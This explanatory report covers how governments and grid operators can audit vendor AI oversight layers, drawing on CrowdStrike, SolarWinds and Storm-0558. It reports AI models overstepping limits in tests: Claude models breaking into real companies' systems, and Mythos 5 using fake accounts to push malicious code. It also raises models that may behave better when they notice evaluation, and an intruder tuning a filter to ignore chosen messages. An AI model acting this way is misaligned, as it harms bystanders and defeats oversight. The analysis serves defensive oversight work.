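The engineers did learn a great deal. In one version of the software for a 4G base station, they found 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. A security fix would have had to reach every copy. A later version of the software contained six copies, so inspection seems to have prompted some cleaning up. The government's cyber security centre blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

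Few buyers could repeat this arrangement. Britain had Huawei's source code, a dedicated laboratory and a decade to use them, and Huawei had a strong commercial reason to cooperate. Huawei also paid for the centre, so it cost the government little.

AI makes some of this checking easier and some of it harder. It is easier to confirm that the deployed model is the one that was tested if the buyer holds the file of parameters. The buyer computes a short digital fingerprint of the file, and if the fingerprint is the same next month, so are the parameters. If the model runs in the vendor's cloud, the buyer normally has to rely on the vendor's assurance that they match. Inspecting the parameters is harder because engineers can't read them as they read source code. Coding agents can now inspect the readable parts of the layer, such as the gateway, much faster than the engineers in Banbury could.

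Frequent updates would make an oversight system hard to check even if the government had full access. If the vendor retunes its filters every week, the version the government began inspecting will be about a dozen updates old by the end of a three-month inspection. Version pinning, a buyer's right to keep a tested version in service until it chooses to change, would solve this but would also delay fixes for newly discovered jailbreaks.

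### What a buyer can test from outside

A buyer without access to the code can still send its own attacks through the layer and count how many get past. Suppose the grid company plants 200 known prompt injections in maintenance notes each month. If the filter catches 95% of them, about 10 will get through, though chance will typically move that number by about three. A month with 20 misses would be a strong sign that the filter had become worse. A fall from 95% to 94% would produce only about 12 misses, which is within normal monthly variation. The company would need roughly 2,000 tests a month to detect a change that small within a month.

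AI can write that many test cases cheaply, so cost no longer rules this out. The contract might still prohibit it, because vendors' standard terms often forbid customers from trying to bypass safeguards. The tests also cover only attacks the tester thought of. If the tests all look alike, the vendor can tune the product to them, even unintentionally, without making it more effective against real attackers.

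A government buyer cannot see from outside who receives the vendor's alerts, how quickly anyone reads them or whether the monitor covers every place where the AI runs. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, makes a similar case about AI developers in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. A tester who gets only the finished model can't examine those controls.

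### When a developer checks its own monitors

A developer that monitors its own model has a conflict of interest, because each failure it finds can delay a product or lose it a contract. The conflict can do damage even if everyone is honest, because people who design a search for failures tend to look where they expect to find them, and nobody else may notice where they didn't look. OpenAI has written that outside assessors add protection against "self-confirmation".

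In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Before the disclosure, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did.

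Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a set that an earlier search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This second scan found no further incident of similar severity.

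Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth incident, and it did so because it was preparing to show its records to an outsider. Audits work in roughly this way in Burnat and Davidson's model, where the prospect of exposure makes the vendor work harder. One case can't show that this happens in general. The wider scan also relied on Claude to judge its own records. If Claude tends to overlook a particular kind of misbehaviour, it may do so both when acting and when judging the records.

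Outsiders have found other faults that developers had missed or not reported. METR stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). In its February risk report, Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of how staff used the model, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

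### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Independent audit access means someone other than the vendor can test a system and report on it without the vendor's permission. By that standard, most AI reviews published so far were not fully independent.

METR's review of October 20, 2026 is an example. Anthropic had argued that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's risk report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the text but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing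 its comments.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did. This last finding may matter most to a government that relies on a vendor's monitoring, because a ministry that read only the public report would have thought better of the monitors than the reviewers did.

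That autumn, after the large AI companies had pledged in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced access similar to an employee's for a team from METR. Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

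OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Each organisation has its own scope. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of one outside assessment. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks assessing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve participating staff and decides on every request for more access. Transluce takes no payment. It will report which requests OpenAI refused, and it can appeal to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee receives the full findings,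 but the public version must leave out results on models OpenAI uses only internally.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What the developer can do to the published report |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues' review of Anthropic, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Veto it or redact any part |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Internal tools and staff, much as an employee would | Redact within fixed categories, no veto |
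| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks | Request redactions, bar results on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Training, tests and internal use of models, within set limits, for four months | Redact confidential information, request a delay |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its working conditions in public as essential to the project. Such an explanation lets readers judge how much a clean result shows. If an evaluator reports no problems after seeing two systems out of ten, the finding covers only those two.

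METR (2026) gave its view on whether each of five redactions in an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was justified. After reviewing OpenAI's safety testing for an open-weight model, METR (2025) disclosed that it had removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request but kept its conclusions. Neither case suggests that a company used confidentiality to hide an embarrassing result, though outsiders have to rely largely on METR for that.

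OpenAI's programme gives assessors less than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but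 agreed that the programme falls short of the pledge.

An evaluator with wider access may still not be independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can take back any authority it has granted.

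METR's record is evidence against the idea that it is lenient with Anthropic. Its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data and found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's own early-warning thresholds. The objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners.

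Funding may also affect evaluators' independence. Anthropic's standards for evaluators include financial independence. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. It also concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. If part of Anthropic's money pays for evaluations of Anthropic, the evaluators will have a reason to keep their client happy, as financial auditors do.

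Even a fully independent evaluator with complete access would lack good tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing." Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a capable AI system would try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to check. An oversight layer should be easier to audit than such a system, because a buyer can count how many planted attacks a filter stops and compare a log with what the agent did. Cotra's objection applies mostly to the model behind the filter and to monitors that are AI models.

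All these arrangements cover what happens at the developers. None of the published terms gives an evaluator the right to examine the filters and logs used in a ministry or a power company.

### What government testers can examine

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test commercial models before and after release, by agreement with the developers. They often have little time. The British institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

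Both bodies have tested guardrails as well as models. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US centre had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British testers tried to get past OpenAI's filters against biological misuse and submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports. For that work, OpenAI gave them unpublished details of its safeguards, along with its monitoring model's written reasoning. Government staff can therefore inspect a vendor's oversight layer closely when the vendor lets them.

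In a different kind of test, the UK institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and Anthropic's cyber safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Such a test shows a buyer what the model might do if the oversight layer failed, but it doesn't measure how often the layer would have stopped it.

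The institute published its own account in August, and in October it and Anthropic released separate investigations. They agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed on why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation was better training, and the other was that the newer models had noticed they were being evaluated, in which case the good results might not carry over to real use. If only Anthropic had investigated, a government buyer would have received one explanation and might not have known that experts disputed it.

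Such bodies' authority to test classified deployments depends on the country and the kind of network. In the European Union, the AI Office can demand information from the developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. But the AI Act, which gives it those powers, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. AI used by a European grid company is therefore open to more outside inspection than AI used by a European army.

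A government can test a vendor's AI model even when the work is secret. In 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, tested Claude in a top-secret environment to see whether it would reveal sensitive nuclear information. The agency later worked with Anthropic on a filter that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. It had the clearances and expertise that private evaluators usually lack, but it also needed Anthropic's cooperation.

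The Pentagon has its own test office, under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, with a legal right to the department's records and data. That right may not cover the filters in OpenAI's safety stack, though the blacked-out section of the OpenAI contract may give the department a separate right to test them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 46 people, about half its previous size.

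## What happens when one shared oversight product stops working?

An audit covers the version that the auditor saw, but a vendor may change parts of a product several times a day. On July 19, 2024, the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released one such change, a routine update to its Falcon software, which crashed millions of Windows computers, many of them in governments and emergency services. The crash is a well-documented case of a shared monitoring product failing for many customers at once. AI services have outages too, but no public account appears to measure how an outage affected a government or an infrastructure operator.

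Falcon does a job similar to that of an AI oversight layer, though it is not one. Its sensor, a program installed on each customer's computers, monitors other programs and can block them. CrowdStrike writes the detection rules and sends them out from its cloud.

### How one detection rule crashed the computers it protected

Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls everything else on the machine. From there it can stop a malicious program before the program does anything. When an ordinary application fails, only that application closes, but a failure in the kernel can stop the whole computer.

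CrowdStrike updated its product in two ways. It tested new versions of the sensor at length and released them in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec* reports from testimony to Congress that detection rules went out faster, 10 to 12 times a day. The company classed these rules as configuration data, not code, and did not stage their release or let customers delay them.

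CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when a new sensor version introduced a type of rule for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The rule type's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. Nobody noticed because all the tests, including 12 fixed automated cases, had a wildcard in the 21st field, as did the four rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value, and the four rules worked normally.

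On July 19 the company released two more rules, one of which required a particular value in field 21. A checking program, the Content Validator, compared the rules with the definition, which also listed 21 fields, and passed them. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company trusted this check, along with a stress test from March and the success of the earlier rules. On customers' machines, the sensor then tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, which led it to read invalid memory and crashed Windows.

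CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes. Macs and Linux machines were unaffected, as were Windows computers that were offline during that time. The withdrawal did little to help many of the others, because they restarted, loaded the sensor and crashed again before they could download a correction.

A customer could have tested its sensor version thoroughly, refused newer ones and still received the faulty rule. A contract for AI oversight could leave the same gap. If it lets a ministry pin the version of the filter's software but not its thresholds or lists of known attacks, the vendor can still change the filter's behaviour overnight.

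### Handwritten emergency calls and a ten-day recovery

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was out of proportion to that share because CrowdStrike's customers included many organisations that run critical services. The company's website listed 41 US states as users, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Face Service Disruptions Amid Global CrowdStrike Upheaval* (2024).

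The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) describes the outage's effects on public safety. In Phoenix and Portland, 911 calls still went through, but dispatchers had to handle them without their computer systems. Police in Middletown, Ohio, and state troopers in Alaska announced that 911 calls were not getting through and published other numbers. Firefighters in Columbus, Ohio, could not receive dispatch information in their vehicles. In Ocean City, Maryland, the outage affected alarms that automatically alert the fire department.

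The disruption varied across federal agencies. The Social Security Administration closed its offices that Friday and reopened them on Monday, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Some staff at the Department of Homeland Security could not log in to their desktop computers but worked through phones and virtual desktops. The federal disaster agency, FEMA, had system problems but found no effect on lifesaving work. Elsewhere, airlines cancelled flights and hospitals missed appointments. Geller (2026), a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion.

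About 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online again by July 29, and that number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. The vendor withdrew the faulty update in 78 minutes, but recovery took about ten days. A vendor that had promised to fix any bad update within two hours would have kept its promise here, yet customers could have learned very little from that promise about when their own machines would work.

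The Congressional Research Service compares the CrowdStrike outage with an AT&T outage five months earlier, which also began with a faulty update. AT&T was updating its own network, whereas CrowdStrike was updating software on its customers' computers, so an emergency centre could have lost its dispatch system even if its staff had changed nothing that day.

### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft have changed

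CrowdStrike corrected the field count, made the sensor check the length of a list before reading it, and began testing every new rule before release. It now releases rules to a small group of machines first, and to larger groups, called rings, only if the first group stays healthy. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can set slower schedules for critical machines or pin a particular version of the rules. The sensor also now detects when a machine keeps crashing and automatically switches it to safe mode.

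The staged release would very probably have limited the damage from the July fault, because crashes are obvious. A faulty AI monitor may keep running with no visible sign of a problem. Suppose an update makes a filter score jailbreaks at 0.40 instead of 0.98. The first ring then has fewer alerts and no crashes, so nothing seems wrong and the vendor sends the update to everyone else. A staged release would catch this only if someone planted known attacks in the first ring and counted how many the filter stopped, as the grid company could do with its maintenance notes.

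Microsoft has tried to reduce the damage that a faulty security product can do. It now requires the security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually, and it has built Quick Machine Recovery, which finds widespread startup failures and downloads a repair. This feature is off by default in the Pro and Enterprise editions of Windows 11, so an agency that has not enabled it would still have to arrange its own repairs.

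The larger project moves security products out of the kernel. Microsoft announced a private trial of the new platform for July 2025 (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025) and made the platform generally available on November 17, 2026 (*What's next*). CrowdStrike plans an early 2027 release of Falcon that uses the platform, but describes the platform as adding to its kernel-level protection, not replacing it.

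CrowdStrike has reasons to keep some code in the kernel. Windows specialists told Geller in March 2026, before the platform's release, that a product outside the kernel detected a new program only after it had started, possibly too late to stop one that did its damage quickly. Malware could also disable such a product more easily. The new platform lets products outside the kernel block some events, which may partly solve the first problem. An AI oversight layer faces much the same trade-off. A gateway that approves every command can stop a bad one, but when it breaks, no command gets through. A monitor that only reads the logs can break without disrupting anything, but its warning may come too late to prevent damage such as a burned-out transformer.

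### Should the AI keep running when its oversight stops?

When an oversight layer stops working, it can fail open, which lets the AI run unwatched, or fail closed, which stops the AI too. CrowdStrike had designed the part of its sensor that reads rules to handle bad content without crashing, so in effect it meant the sensor to fail open, but the sensor crashed and crashed Windows too. A buyer that wants a particular failure mode would therefore have to test for it, for instance by cutting the connection to the filter or feeding a test system a broken update. A break-in or a government order might also stop the layer, and the buyer would again have to choose between failing open and failing closed.

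The grid company could start by comparing the hourly cost of stopping the AI with the expected hourly damage from running it unwatched. Suppose the agent's alarm summaries are worth $2,000 an hour on a hot afternoon. Suppose also that about once in 1,000 hours, the filter blocks a planted instruction that would have produced a misleading summary and cost the company $500,000. The expected damage from running unwatched is then $500 an hour, so the summaries should continue.

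The answer is different for relay settings. If the agent's changes are also worth $2,000 an hour but a planted instruction could destroy $10 million of equipment, the expected damage is $10,000 an hour, so the changes should stop. A gateway on the company's own machines can handle both cases. When the filter stops responding, the gateway lets the agent keep reading but lowers the limit on changes the agent can make without approval from 5% to zero, so every proposed change goes to the supervisor.

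This calculation assumes an average rate of attack, but an attacker who caused the outage or has noticed it will attack more often than average. If the chance of a planted instruction rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 an hour, the expected damage from the summaries alone is $5,000 an hour, and the company should stop them too. The company may not know for some time whether the outage is an accident or an attack. It might reasonably fail open for the first half hour, then fail closed if nobody has found the cause.

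In combat, stopping the AI can be more dangerous than letting it run unchecked. Consider an air-defence crew that uses AI to rank incoming drones by the threat they pose. If the oversight layer stops during an attack and fails closed, the AI stops too, and the crew must rank dozens of targets by hand. If it fails open, they keep the ranking, but nothing checks whether the enemy has fed false reports into it. A crew that makes every firing decision itself would probably do better with the unchecked ranking, provided the screen warns them that oversight has stopped. If the AI can launch interceptors on its own, a false report could bring down a friendly aircraft, so the case for stopping the launches is much stronger. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), a workshop report for the US Air Force by Fred Schneider and Ken Birman, calls availability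 "crucial to combat and command/control".

Failing closed also does less harm when people can still do the work. The dispatchers in Phoenix could write down callers' details because they knew what to ask. A control room that has let an agent sort its alarms for five years may have few people who can sort them quickly, so a fail-closed rule that was sensible at first could become dangerous.

Some buyers have no choice to make. Under its agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI runs both its model and its safety stack in the cloud, where an outage could easily take down both. A buyer can choose only if it controls something between the model and the equipment, such as the grid company's gateway.

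### Twenty agencies and one product

Suppose twenty agencies each face a 5% chance of a serious oversight outage in any year. On average, one agency will have an outage each year (20 × 0.05) whether or not they share a product, but sharing one makes it more likely that many agencies will have outages at the same time.

If the twenty products fail independently, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. The chance that exactly *k* agencies' products fail is C(20, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(20−*k*), where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* agencies out of twenty. Adding the terms from ten to twenty gives the chance that at least ten fail, about 1 in 90 million. If all twenty agencies share one product and its failure reaches every customer, that chance is 5%. The table adds two cases in between.

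| Products in use | Chance that any agency fails in a year | Chance that ten or more fail | Chance that all twenty fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, shared by all | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Two, with ten agencies each | 9.75% | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Four, with five agencies each | 18.5% | 1.4% | 1 in 160,000 |
| Twenty, with one agency each | 64% | 1 in 90 million | Practically zero |

The shared product has the most years without an incident, 95 in 100 compared with 36 in 100 for twenty separate products. An official who judged suppliers by how often something went wrong would choose the shared product, and would probably be pleased with the choice for a decade or more.

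A bad year is much worse with one shared product, however, because agencies that fail together cannot help each other. If the government had enough spare specialists to rescue three agencies and each agency used a separate product, more than three would fail in only 1.6% of years, and rarely in the same week. With one product, seventeen agencies would be waiting for help in 5% of years.

A shared product might still be the better choice if it failed less often. If total harm is the sum of the harm to each agency, any failure rate below 5% is an improvement. But if harm grows with the square of the number of agencies affected, twenty failing together do 400 times the harm of one. The shared product would then have to fail in fewer than about 0.5% of years, a tenth of the rate for the separate products. Even this threshold is lenient, because the calculation treats all the separate failures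 in a year as simultaneous, which overstates their harm.

The 1 in 90 million figure is too optimistic for real agencies, because their products often share components. If twenty vendors rent the same cloud, and that cloud has a 1% yearly chance of a failure that takes them all down, the yearly chance that ten or more agencies' products fail is at least 1%, nearly 900,000 times higher. Counting an agency's suppliers can therefore badly overstate its protection. For example, three platforms common in the US government all used Claude. The table also leaves out the possibility that separate monitors keep running but miss the same attack.

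### The case for one product anyway

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the best-known argument against relying on one product. Windows then accounted for 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States, which the report called a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. It argued that spare computers protect against random faults, but that spares with the same flaw all fall to the same attack. It proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the machines in a government or a critical industry. A trade association that had long opposed Microsoft published the report, but stated that Geer and his colleagues had reached their conclusions independently.

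Their main examples were worms, programs that spread from one vulnerable computer to the next. The Slammer worm exploited a flaw that many customers had not patched, although a patch had been available for six months. Fast automatic updates solve that problem, but they also delivered CrowdStrike's faulty rule to its customers within 78 minutes, without it having to spread from machine to machine.

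Birman and Schneider's workshop advised the Air Force to proceed with its plan to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Its participants expected most attacks at the time to exploit badly configured machines. A few experts can set up one standard configuration well, but a thousand different machines will almost certainly include some with mistakes. Variety can also help an intruder, who needs to break into only the weakest machine if the others trust it.

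*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) describes combining uniformity with small differences inside each copy, such as in how it arranges its memory, as "a very sensible defense". The differences are needed because attackers would look for flaws in the common software once the easy mistakes were gone. This defense works only some of the time, and it turns a break-in into a crash, so in the terms used for AI oversight, the protected system fails closed. The workshop also had no data on whether configuration mistakes were the main problem, and it was concerned with attackers. Differences in memory layout would probably not have saved many computers from CrowdStrike's rule, since every copy of the sensor had the same missing field.

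Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, later qualified the 2003 warning. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) points out that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still differ in firewalls, settings and patches. Such differences gave little protection in July 2024, when the fault came through the security product itself. Schneier also argued that diversity costs money and requires expertise, and that two products are little better than one.

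The table partly supports him. Under a 50% cap, the twenty agencies could use two products. That cuts the yearly chance of a total outage from 5% to 0.25%, but nearly doubles the chance that at least ten agencies lose oversight at once. Using four products lowers both risks compared with using one, but it makes small outages more frequent and adds three products to learn.

The case for uniform AI oversight rests mostly on expertise. Twenty agencies that each set their own thresholds will make more mistakes than one good team, and a shared vendor can block a new jailbreak for all of them within the hour. Delaying each update by a day at eighteen of the agencies would protect them from faults that appear immediately, but it would also leave them exposed to the new jailbreak for an extra day. The delay would not protect any agency from an outage of the vendor's cloud.

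The expense Schneier described has probably fallen since 2010, because he was thinking of human administrators who had to master a second system, and coding agents can now do part of their work. A government that rejected a second oversight product as too expensive a few years ago may find that its cost estimate is out of date.

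## What does an attacker gain by breaking into the oversight vendor?

CrowdStrike's customers knew within minutes that something was wrong, because their computers crashed. An intruder who took over a security vendor's update channel would try to avoid crashing any computers, so that customers would keep trusting the product while it leaked their data or passwords.

### What an intruder could read, change and silence

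Suppose the grid company's vendor runs the whole oversight layer from its own cloud. The input filter has to read every question and maintenance note before the model does, so an intruder at the vendor could read them too. Within a few months, the engineers' questions would show which transformers run close to their limits and which relays the engineers distrust. The oversight logs would put in one place information that the company may keep in a dozen separate systems.

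The gateway would be a more valuable target because it stores the passwords to the control system. If the vendor hosts it, an intruder could send commands to the relays without involving the agent. They could also edit the list of permitted actions so that the agent could raise an overload setting by 50%, rather than 5%, without approval.

Remote updates would let the intruder change the filter without entering the company's network. If they switched off blocking, the company would notice at its next monthly test, when every planted prompt injection got through. A more careful intruder could make the filter ignore one kind of message that only they would send, and the test results would look normal.

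That danger is an inference from how oversight layers work. There appears to be no public case of an attacker silencing a government's AI monitor through its vendor. In the documented cases, attackers got in through security tools, monitoring software or a cloud provider's login system, and then stole data.

### SolarWinds and the price of a shared target

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, which many federal agencies used to monitor network activity and manage connected devices. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company's network as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022). SolarWinds later unknowingly sent out Orion updates that contained the intruders' code.

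GAO cites SolarWinds' estimate that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update. The intruders exploited only a smaller group of valuable targets, mainly to spy on them. They gained access to the networks of nine federal agencies, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022).

The warning came from FireEye, a cybersecurity firm outside both the vendor and the government. FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020 and later informed SolarWinds. Russian intelligence had first entered SolarWinds' network nearly two years earlier. For months it used Orion, which customers had bought to monitor their networks, to enter those networks.

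A spy agency might target the vendor because one break-in could reach every agency the vendor serves. Suppose an attempt on one government agency costs $2 million and works half the time, so each success costs $4 million on average. Suppose also that an attempt on the agencies' shared vendor costs $20 million and works one time in four, so each success costs $80 million on average. If the vendor serves twenty agencies, the attacker still pays $4 million for each agency it reaches, but the cost falls to $800,000 if the vendor serves a hundred.

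The vendor's size also helps the defence, because a company with a hundred government customers can pay for a security team that none of them could afford alone. In the example, that team would have to raise the cost of a successful break-in fivefold, to $400 million, to bring the attacker's cost back to $4 million per agency. Microsoft's record in 2023 gives some reason to doubt that a large vendor will spend the money.

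Recovering from SolarWinds was difficult partly because agencies could not tell what had happened to them. GAO found that agencies had preserved different amounts of data, which limited the evidence, and that information sharing between them was often slow. Only nine agencies could say with confidence whether they had been affected, according to SC Media. This is a separate count from the nine agencies whose networks the Russians entered. Nineteen agencies did not report SolarWinds as a "major incident", and 16 of them gave no further explanation.

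If its AI oversight vendor were broken into, an agency would need to know which alerts the monitor should have raised but didn't. The monitor's own logs would be poor evidence, since the intruder might have changed them. The agency could replay old traffic through a clean copy of the monitor, but only if it had kept the traffic somewhere the vendor could not reach.

### One stolen key and 60,000 emails

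In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of US officials who were managing relations with China. Investigators link the group to the Chinese government. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US body of officials and outside experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

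When a user logs in to a cloud service, the service issues a token, which works like a visitor's pass. The service signs the token with a secret key, and other parts of the service accept any token with a valid signature, so anyone who has the key can create tokens that the service will accept. Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer email accounts. A flaw in Microsoft's software let the same key work for company and government accounts. With the key and the flaw, the group could open essentially any mailbox in the world on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

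The group opened relatively few mailboxes. The victims were 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. They included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China, and Congressman Don Bacon. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Microsoft believes the group limited itself to reduce the chance of detection, so the number of known victims is a poor measure of how much power an intruder had.

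Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. Its staff replaced keys of this type by hand, but they stopped in 2021 after a large cloud outage that Microsoft traced to the manual process. Nobody set up an alert for keys that were too old. Stopping the replacements avoided another outage that customers would notice, but it left the old key valid for two more years.

The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Other large cloud companies already had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google recorded many of the tokens it issued in a database so that it could recognise forgeries, and some providers limited each key to one customer. If an oversight vendor limited its keys this way, a stolen key would expose one ministry's data instead of potentially every customer's.

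Microsoft had 46 hypotheses but still didn't know how the group had obtained the key when the board finished its work. In September 2023 it said that the key had probably leaked into a file saved during a system crash. Soon afterwards it realised that it had found no such file containing the key, but it didn't correct the explanation until March 2024. It told the board that the errors were "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who thought Microsoft had found the cause would also think it had fixed the problem. A ministry judging whether its monitor was safe again would likewise depend on what the vendor chose to publish.

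One of Microsoft's theories about how the key was stolen involves Affirmed Networks, a 5G company it finished buying in April 2020. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised an engineer's computer there. The engineer received a Microsoft login, and in 2021 the group used it to enter the corporate network, where it looked for documents on how Microsoft verified users. Microsoft has no direct evidence that this led to the theft of the key, but the board warned that attackers may use a newly acquired company to get into its parent. That warning is relevant to AI oversight because large security firms have been buying guardrail makers.

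### The log that other victims had not bought

The State Department discovered the theft before Microsoft did. On June 15, 2023, its security staff noticed unusual access to its mail systems. The next day they received several alerts from "Big Yellow Taxi", a rule they had written themselves that compared the programs opening mailboxes with those that normally did so. The rule had given false alarms before, and the activity could have been innocent, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft. Microsoft then identified the other 21 organisations.

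The rule relied on a log called MailItemsAccessed, which Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium service. State had the log because it had bought Microsoft's G5 licence, but few if any of the other victims had it. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, later tested the attack and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving traces in the log.

The Commerce Department had no G5 licence and learned of the theft from Microsoft a week after State discovered it. Microsoft first told Commerce that the group had taken data on June 21, and later found that the access began on June 6. Microsoft turned on the fuller logging for Commerce but could not supply the earlier records because it had never collected them. For the same reason, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity in British accounts.

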